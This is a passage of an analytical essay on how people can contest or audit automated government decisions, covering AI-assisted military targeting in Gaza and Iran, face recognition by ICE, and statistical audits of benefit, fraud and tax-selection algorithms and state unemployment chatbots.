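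A person stopped in the street may have no time to challenge a face recognition match. ICE officers use a face recognition app called Mobile Fortify. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, told *404 Media* in 2025 that ICE treated a match as definitive and that officers could disregard a birth certificate. In January 2026 the same outlet reported that the app had given two different wrong names for one woman. If Thompson's account is right, officers can ignore the evidence that could correct such a mistake.

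### What armies do instead of hearings

The law of war puts duties on the attacker instead of giving enemy soldiers notice of the evidence against them and a chance to reply. The main written rules are in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but both accept that they must distinguish fighters from civilians and take feasible precautions.

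| Duty | Safeguard it resembles | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Review whether a new weapon can be used lawfully | Scrutiny of a rule before an agency adopts it | The public has no say |
| Do everything feasible to verify that a target is military | An official's duty to examine the evidence | The target can't correct it |
| Warn civilians of an attack that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit | Notice | It helps people leave, but not dispute the target |
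| Have a commander approve the attack, often with a lawyer's advice | Human review | Seconds may matter |
| Investigate suspected violations afterwards | An appeal or an audit | It cannot reverse a death |

The attacker must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. This is one of the duties for which software could be more useful, because it could keep checking for new information until the last moment.

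The Protocol requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The US Defense Department adopted a similar presumption in its law of war manual in 2023. Such a presumption puts the burden of proof on the attacker, as the Kadi judgment put it on the EU. In war, though, the attacker usually judges whether it has met that burden.

A legal review before use may miss software that only recommends people or buildings as targets, because a government can argue that the software isn't a weapon. A review also covers only the version the lawyers saw, not later changes to the model or its threshold.

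### Israel's targeting systems in Gaza

The Israeli military has acknowledged using a system called the Gospel to suggest targets. In November 2023 it said on its website that the system used automatic tools to produce targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the military, told the news site *Ynet* that year that the army had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, while the machine produced 100 in a day. The military says that analysts check the system's recommendations.

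Press accounts of a second system, Lavender, are much more disputed. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* and its partner *Local Call* published interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers, who said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving an attack, mainly to check that the target was male. The officers said the army had approved this way of working after checking a sample of several hundred people and finding that Lavender was right about 90 percent of the time.

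If that rate applied to all 37,000, about 3,700 of the people marked were not militants. The officers said the mistakes included police and civil defence workers, whose communications resembled those of militants, and people with the same name as a militant. They also said the number of people marked depended on where the army set the threshold. Checking the whole list would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds per person, or 74,000 hours at two hours per person.

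The military replied that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people it may attack, and said that analysts must independently verify each target. The officers are anonymous, so their account is hard to test. But in February 2023 the commander of an Israeli military intelligence AI centre told a conference in Tel Aviv that his unit had used machine learning to find new Hamas operatives, adding that people made the decisions. His statement is hard to reconcile with the military's denial. Calling Lavender a database also does not settle how officers used it, since a database that ranks people can work as a target list if nobody checks the ranking.

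A careful reviewer can still catch a system's mistakes. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that an Israeli officer had found a spreadsheet, titled "finals" in Arabic, attached to several people's profiles. It listed about 1,000 school pupils taking exams, whom the system had wrongly treated as possible militants. The officer noticed the error because he opened the document, which would be hard to do in a 20-second review.

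### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israeli intelligence officers told the Associated Press that they had used AI to sift through data when choosing targets for the June 2025 attack on Iran. The United States used similar tools when it and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. In March 2026, *The Washington Post* reported that the US military's Maven Smart System, which included Anthropic's Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets, ranked them by importance and supplied their coordinates.

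Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign, confirmed that month that his forces were using AI to sort through large amounts of data. He said people would always make the final decisions about what to attack. Neither he nor the press accounts reported how many suggestions reviewers had rejected or how long they had spent on each, so his statement shows who was responsible but little about how well they checked.

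On the first day of that war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials said it killed more than 150 people, most of them children. *The New York Times* reported in March 2026 that a preliminary American military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Officers had reportedly used outdated information that showed the school as part of a neighbouring naval base, although a wall had separated the two for years.

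The reports did not establish that AI had selected the school, and an outdated database entry can also mislead a person working without AI. But software that speeds up the ranking of targets can also spread such an error more quickly. A rule that no target may go to a commander without a recent image would be a simple way to verify targets, comparable to the payroll check that Britain's tax authority dropped before it stopped families' child benefit.

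### Can review and investigation replace individual rights?

If a target cannot take part, one answer is strict checks before an attack and an independent investigation afterwards. Israel's Supreme Court took roughly this approach in a 2006 ruling on targeted killings, which required well-founded information about the person's identity and activities, arrest instead of killing where feasible, and a thorough, independent investigation after the attack.

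For combat, testing the software is the only realistic approach. Testing also has an advantage over individual hearings when software repeats a mistake. A police officer in Gaza could not know that a program was confusing police with militants, but someone testing the program on known police officers could find out.

An independent check should replace notice and a hearing only where telling the person would defeat a lawful attack, not in every decision that a government connects with security. Kadi, the No Fly List passengers and the foreign students could all answer an accusation without defeating the purpose of the freeze or refusal, at least once it had taken effect. Officials had good reasons to keep some evidence secret, but those reasons did not require them to keep the decision secret.

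Testing a targeting system is also harder than testing a benefits system. A benefits agency can compare a decision with a payslip. The army reportedly found Lavender 90 percent accurate, but it presumably compared the results with its own intelligence. If Lavender repeated a mistake in that intelligence, the army would have counted the result as correct. Outside investigators could use hospital records, videos and interviews with survivors, but they may not reach the site for months.

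Armed forces have a poor record of investigating themselves. In August 2021 an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children. The military first said it had stopped an Islamic State bomber. It admitted the mistake 19 days later, after *The New York Times* showed that the driver worked for an aid group. An air force general found no violation of the law, and nobody was disciplined.

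The research group Action on Armed Violence examined 52 cases in which the Israeli military had said it was investigating or would investigate alleged wrongdoing between October 2023 and June 2025. The cases include abuse of detainees as well as attacks. The group found that the military had closed seven without finding fault and that another 39 were unresolved or had no reported outcome. Some of those 39 may still lead to charges. The military says it examines exceptional incidents and refers suspected crimes to military police.

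A government can also weaken its own checks. In March 2025, American news organisations reported that the Pentagon was moving to close offices it had created to reduce civilian harm. A military review office may depend on the leaders whose decisions it examines, whereas a court can hear Fikre's case without the FBI's consent.

People outside the armed forces can sometimes supply information before an attack. Aid groups, for example, tell armies where their staff will be, which is the closest equivalent to a hearing that war allows. This safeguard failed in April 2024, when Israeli drones killed seven World Central Kitchen workers although the charity had coordinated their journey with the military. The military blamed mistaken identification and breaches of its procedures, and dismissed two officers within days.

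Survivors and relatives can also give evidence afterwards, and a government can compensate them without revealing an informer's name. To use their evidence, an investigator needs a full record of how the software and the approving officer reached the decision. If an army keeps only the officer's approval, the investigator can't tell whether the data was wrong, the model processed it incorrectly or the officer ignored a warning.

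## Can audits find what individual cases miss?

An audit is a systematic check of many decisions, or of the system behind them, by someone other than the person affected. A claimant knows her own case and can spot a wrong wage figure in it, but a single mother can't learn from one refusal letter whether the agency refuses single mothers more often than other people with the same income. An auditor can compare groups of people, count how often wage figures are wrong, and run the software on invented cases to find faults in its code.

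Some software never gives people a decision to challenge. *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology* (2024) examines online screening tools that tell households whether they might qualify for benefits. These tools make no official determination and leave no paper trail, and some erase what the household entered. A family wrongly told it doesn't qualify may never apply, so it has nothing to appeal. An auditor can find these errors by entering hundreds of made-up households and comparing the results with the law.

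### What 71 lawsuits reveal

In *How Do Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, Gules-Guctas (2025) analysed 71 American court dockets from lawsuits challenging algorithm-based decisions about disability, unemployment or food benefits. The study traces the failures to flawed data, design choices and limits inherent in the systems, any of which can distort the law when an agency turns it into code.

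Idaho's disability budgets relied on flawed data, since the state built its formula from a fifth of its records. Michigan made a bad design choice when it let software treat an unanswered questionnaire as fraud. Inherent limits are harder to fix. For example, a formula with a fixed list of questions can't account for a need that none of the questions covers.

Court records can show how systems fail but not how often, because a lawsuit requires someone who suspects a mistake and finds a lawyer. *Naming And Blaming Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Gules-Guctas, 2023) reports that automated decisions are hard to challenge because agencies don't explain them, people don't understand them, and hearings are a poor place to question software. Claimants tended to see an automated decision as an anomaly because it contradicted their past experience, but first-time applicants have no such experience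 to compare it with.

The same research found that lawsuits expose kinds of error that formal audits miss. An auditor who only checks whether a program follows its specification will approve a formula that leaves out an important need, but a person with that need will notice at once. Landau and colleagues also value individual challenges as a way to find systemic errors. An auditor can use a complaint to decide where to look, then establish how many other people have the same problem.

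### How many cases should an auditor check?

To measure an error rate, an auditor picks decisions at random and has someone competent decide each one again from the full evidence. The number of cases depends on the expected error rate and on how precise the answer needs to be:

cases needed = 1.96² × error rate × (1 − error rate) ÷ margin²

The 1.96 corresponds to 95 percent confidence, meaning that about 95 of every 100 such samples would give an estimate within the margin. Suppose the auditor expects about 5 percent of decisions to be wrong and wants to be within one percentage point:

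1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01² = about 1,825 cases

For the same margin of error, an agency that makes 10 million decisions a year needs to sample hardly any more cases than one that makes 100,000. Halving the margin from one percentage point to half a point takes four times as many cases, or about 7,300. If each check costs $150, the one-point sample of 1,825 cases costs about $274,000.

Audits need to sample small groups separately. If 2 percent of claimants have cerebral palsy, a sample of 1,825 will include only about 36 of them. The auditor would notice if the software got half of those cases wrong, but if it got a tenth wrong, the auditor would find three or four errors, which could easily be chance when the general error rate is 5 percent. To detect smaller problems like this, the auditor can draw extra cases from the group and give them less weight when calculating the overall rate.

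Complaints and appeals can't replace a random sample, however many of them an agency collects. Suppose two agencies each refuse 10,000 people, and appeals succeed whenever the refusal was wrong:

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 500 | 2,000 |
| Share of wrongly refused people who appeal | 40% | 10% |
| Successful appeals | 200 | 200 |

Agency B makes four times as many mistakes as Agency A, but their appeal figures look identical. An audit of 1,825 randomly chosen refusals from each agency would find about 91 errors at Agency A and 365 at Agency B.

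Random checks also catch mistakes in claimants' favour, which nobody appeals. During the pandemic, Wisconsin's unemployment agency and Google built a model that could release a delayed claim for payment or leave it for staff. An official said it "made no mistakes", but according to Ho and colleagues, the state's audit bureau reported weekly projected error rates of 5.5 to 26.8 percent over the six months of use. It is unclear how many of those errors came from the model. The agency tested the model only at the start and rejected the bureau's advice to keep testing.

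### Race and American tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses software to choose which tax returns to examine. Many of these tax audits concern the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up the incomes of low- and moderate-income workers. The IRS usually holds a family's refund until the audit is over.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied about 148 million returns and 780,000 tax audits, mainly for 2014. The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated it from people's names and neighbourhoods. They tested their assumptions on a subset of taxpayers who had stated their race in other government records. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, a range that reflects the imperfect estimates of race.

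Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the credit. Fortune (2024) reports that Black taxpayers made 21 percent of the claims but faced 43 percent of the tax audits concerning it. The implied difference in rates is:

(43 ÷ 21) ÷ (57 ÷ 79) = about 2.8

No single taxpayer could have discovered this, because the software did not use race and a letter asking for proof that a child lives with you looks the same whoever receives it.

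Finding the cause was harder, because the IRS normally finds mistakes only in the returns it chooses to examine. If it mostly checks whether people are entitled to claim their children, it will mostly find mistakes in those claims. But the IRS also examines some randomly selected returns almost line by line for research. Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 of these to simulate other ways of choosing whom to audit.

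The researchers traced much of the racial gap in audits to a policy choice. The IRS was looking for people who had claimed too much credit, and Black claimants appeared more likely to have broken the complicated rules on claiming children. The largest amounts of unpaid tax came from people who hid business income, who were disproportionately not Black. Targeting all unpaid tax, while auditing the same number of credit claimants, would have reduced the share of Black taxpayers audited and found more money, though each audit would have cost more. Predicting overclaimed credits more accurately would therefore not have solved the problem.

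The IRS accepted the general findings. In a letter to Congress, Werfel (2023), then the commissioner, promised fewer audits of the Earned Income Tax Credit, changes to the risk score and public results from two pilots. According to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for taxes (TIGTA), the main division responsible started 86,521 audits of the credit in fiscal year 2024, down from 183,607 the year before. It also introduced a new scoring model. The Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) adds that the IRS stopped taking a fixed number of cases from groups of returns whose make-up changed during the tax season.

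Cutting the number of audits spares many Black families an audit but doesn't necessarily make the selection fairer. If the IRS audits 430 Black claimants and 570 others, and then halves both numbers, the ratio between the two audit rates stays the same. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration found in May 2025 that the IRS had no measurable goal for reducing the racial disparity and no results yet from its pilots. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audit selections every year.

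The IRS had 126 AI projects in June 2025, up from 10 in 2022, although only 49 were in operation (The Washington Times (2026)). GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that nobody was responsible for managing AI investments across the IRS. It also warned that fewer tax audits would leave less data for training the models. Fewer audits could also leave less data for checking them, unless the IRS protects its random sample.

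### Rotterdam, Sweden and Britain

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their supposed risk of breaking the rules. The consulting firm Accenture had built it from 12,707 past investigations, and it used 315 pieces of information about each person, including caseworkers' subjective impressions. The city's court of audit warned in 2021 that the results could be biased, and the city suspended the model.

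Lighthouse Reports and *WIRED* later obtained the model and published their tests in 2023. They changed one characteristic at a time to see how the score changed. Being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch tended to raise it. A recipient could not have run this test, because she saw neither her score nor anyone else's. Amsterdam later tested its own model, Smart Check, for bias before piloting it, but different biases appeared once the city used it on real applicants.

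Sweden's social insurance agency used machine learning to select parents for checks when they claimed a benefit for staying home with a sick child. In 2018 a government inspectorate found that the system did not treat applicants equally. The agency called the analysis flawed and kept the system.

In November 2024 Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* published a new analysis of the inspectorate's data. It covered 6,129 people investigated in 2017, 1,047 of them chosen at random. The random cases showed how common mistakes were among claimants generally, so the journalists could check whether the system flagged some groups more than their mistakes justified. They found that the system disproportionately and wrongly flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, people on low incomes and people without degrees. The agency had refused to explain how the system worked, arguing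 that this would help people cheat. It was still using the system six years after the first warning.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses a model to flag possible fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people. An internal analysis from February 2024 compared the model's treatment of different groups and found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department had not tested for bias by race or sex. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request, and *The Guardian* reported it that December. The department had blacked out details such as which age groups fared worse, so outsiders could not judge the size of the problem.

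The department decided it was still reasonable to use the model, partly because a person made the final decision. That defence is weak, because the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment readily followed a discriminatory system.

### Does due process require testing?

Ho and colleagues argue that agencies already have a legal duty to evaluate AI that affects who receives or keeps benefits, because nobody can properly apply the *Mathews* test if the agency has never measured the risk of error. They add that lawsuits tend to focus on the wrong part of the problem. The litigation over Michigan's fraud detection system was largely about the wording of notices and barely addressed how the state could have designed a better system.

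Even a small test would have shown California's unemployment agency that something was badly wrong with its fraud screening. The agency stopped payment on 1.1 million claims that a contractor's software had flagged as possible fraud, and about 600,000 turned out to be legitimate. If officials had first investigated 100 flagged claims chosen at random, they would have estimated the share of false alarms to within about 10 percentage points.

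Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no law states this duty explicitly and that courts are reluctant to tell agencies which studies to carry out. They also worry that a duty to test only AI would favour bad human systems, because agencies rarely measure their staff's mistakes. Too much testing before launch could also delay software that would get people paid sooner. They propose matching the testing to the stakes, allowing small pilots, continuing to measure after launch and measuring the staff as well.

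I think this is the right policy, but its legal basis is less secure. One of their models for litigation is the Missouri food assistance case, in which the judge ordered the state to report call waits and refusals, but an appeals court has since thrown out the statewide order. Testing also can't replace a hearing, because someone wrongly cut off by an accurate system still needs a person to look at her evidence. Gilman, a law professor who runs a legal clinic at the University of Baltimore, is more pessimistic about existing law. She argues that due process, privacy and discrimination law developed to restrain human officials and can't by themselves control large fraud-detection systems.

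### Asking the chatbots

Ho and colleagues also ran their own audit. They searched for chatbots on state unemployment websites, found them in 25 states, and asked each one three questions of increasing difficulty. The results date from July 2025.

| Question | Chatbots that gave a helpful answer |
|---|---|
| How do I file a claim? | 14 of 25 |
| What documents do I need? | 8 of 25 |
| Can I claim if I quit because of my health? | 6 of 25 |

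Georgia had said its chatbot identified requests accurately 99 percent of the time, but the chatbot couldn't answer the question about documents. Most of the chatbots matched questions to prepared answers. Five appeared to use generative AI, so the researchers asked them eleven more questions, including calculations and a question based on a false claim about the law. Mississippi's and Indiana's each got ten right, Florida's nine, Michigan's seven and South Dakota's three.

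Florida's chatbot correctly explained that a claimant's total earnings must be at least 1.5 times their earnings in their best quarter. It then said that $7,000 was too little for someone whose best quarter was $3,000, although the rule required only $4,500. A newer model is less likely to make that arithmetic mistake, but it could still quote an outdated limit. A wrong answer may keep someone from applying, and American courts generally don't hold the government to an employee's mistaken advice.

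The audit was too small to estimate how often real users get bad answers. It also couldn't show whether the chatbots were worse than people, because nobody publishes accuracy figures for state unemployment call centres.

### Test calls to the tax office

The IRS has measured its phone advice for decades. In an initial audit of the helpline, which GAO reported on in 1978, staff answered about 87 percent of questions correctly. Later audits used better questions and samples, and in 1987 GAO found that 38 percent of answers were wrong or incomplete. The two figures are not directly comparable, but the later one made it hard to argue the service was working well.

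The IRS disputed GAO's methods and in 1988 started making its own test calls. GAO checked the system the next year and found it reliable. By 2008 the error rate had fallen to 9 percent, but callers were waiting longer and more of them could not get through, which an audit of accuracy alone would have missed. The IRS now reviews a random sample of recorded calls and reported that a little over 90 percent of its tax law answers in 2023 were accurate.

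The helpline also shows how a test of software can go wrong. In 1989 the IRS tried a program that told staff which questions to ask callers, and accuracy appeared to improve by 21 percent. GAO then pointed out that the IRS hadn't checked whether staff were using the program properly, or at all. The White House budget office refused to fund the project further without more testing.

### Where audits fall short

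An audit does not by itself correct anyone's case. The tax study helped change how the IRS selects returns, but that change doesn't help a mother who lost her credit in 2015 because she couldn't find the right school record. Someone has to find the people affected and reopen their cases. Help for individuals may also be uneven, and the IRS's internal ombudsman, the Taxpayer Advocate Service, has set out to check whether its caseload and results differ between demographic groups.

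Auditors also depend on access. Elzayn and colleagues could study the IRS in such detail because the agency gave them its data and one of them worked there, but IRS policy stopped them from publishing much about how the selection worked. In Sweden, journalists had to use seven-year-old data from an inspectorate because the agency they were investigating would not cooperate. An agency that can refuse an audit will be most tempted to do so when it expects a bad result.

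An error rate is only as reliable as the answers the auditor treats as correct. When someone doesn't reply to an IRS audit letter, the agency generally disallows the credit. A careless auditor would count this as a detected overclaim, though the person may have moved or been unable to understand the letter. If poorer families reply less often, they will appear to cheat more, and a model trained on the results will select more of them for audit. The random research audits are more thorough, but even they cannot always establish where a child lived for most of the year.

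An agency can use an audit mainly to look responsible, as the Board of Veterans' Appeals seems to have done with its quality reviews. It can easily produce a reassuring figure by choosing simple cases, leaving out the groups most likely to have problems, or counting only undeniable errors. This is harder when an outside auditor draws the sample, defines errors in advance and publishes the results. Sweden's inspectorate was independent and published its findings, but it could not make the agency it audited act on them.
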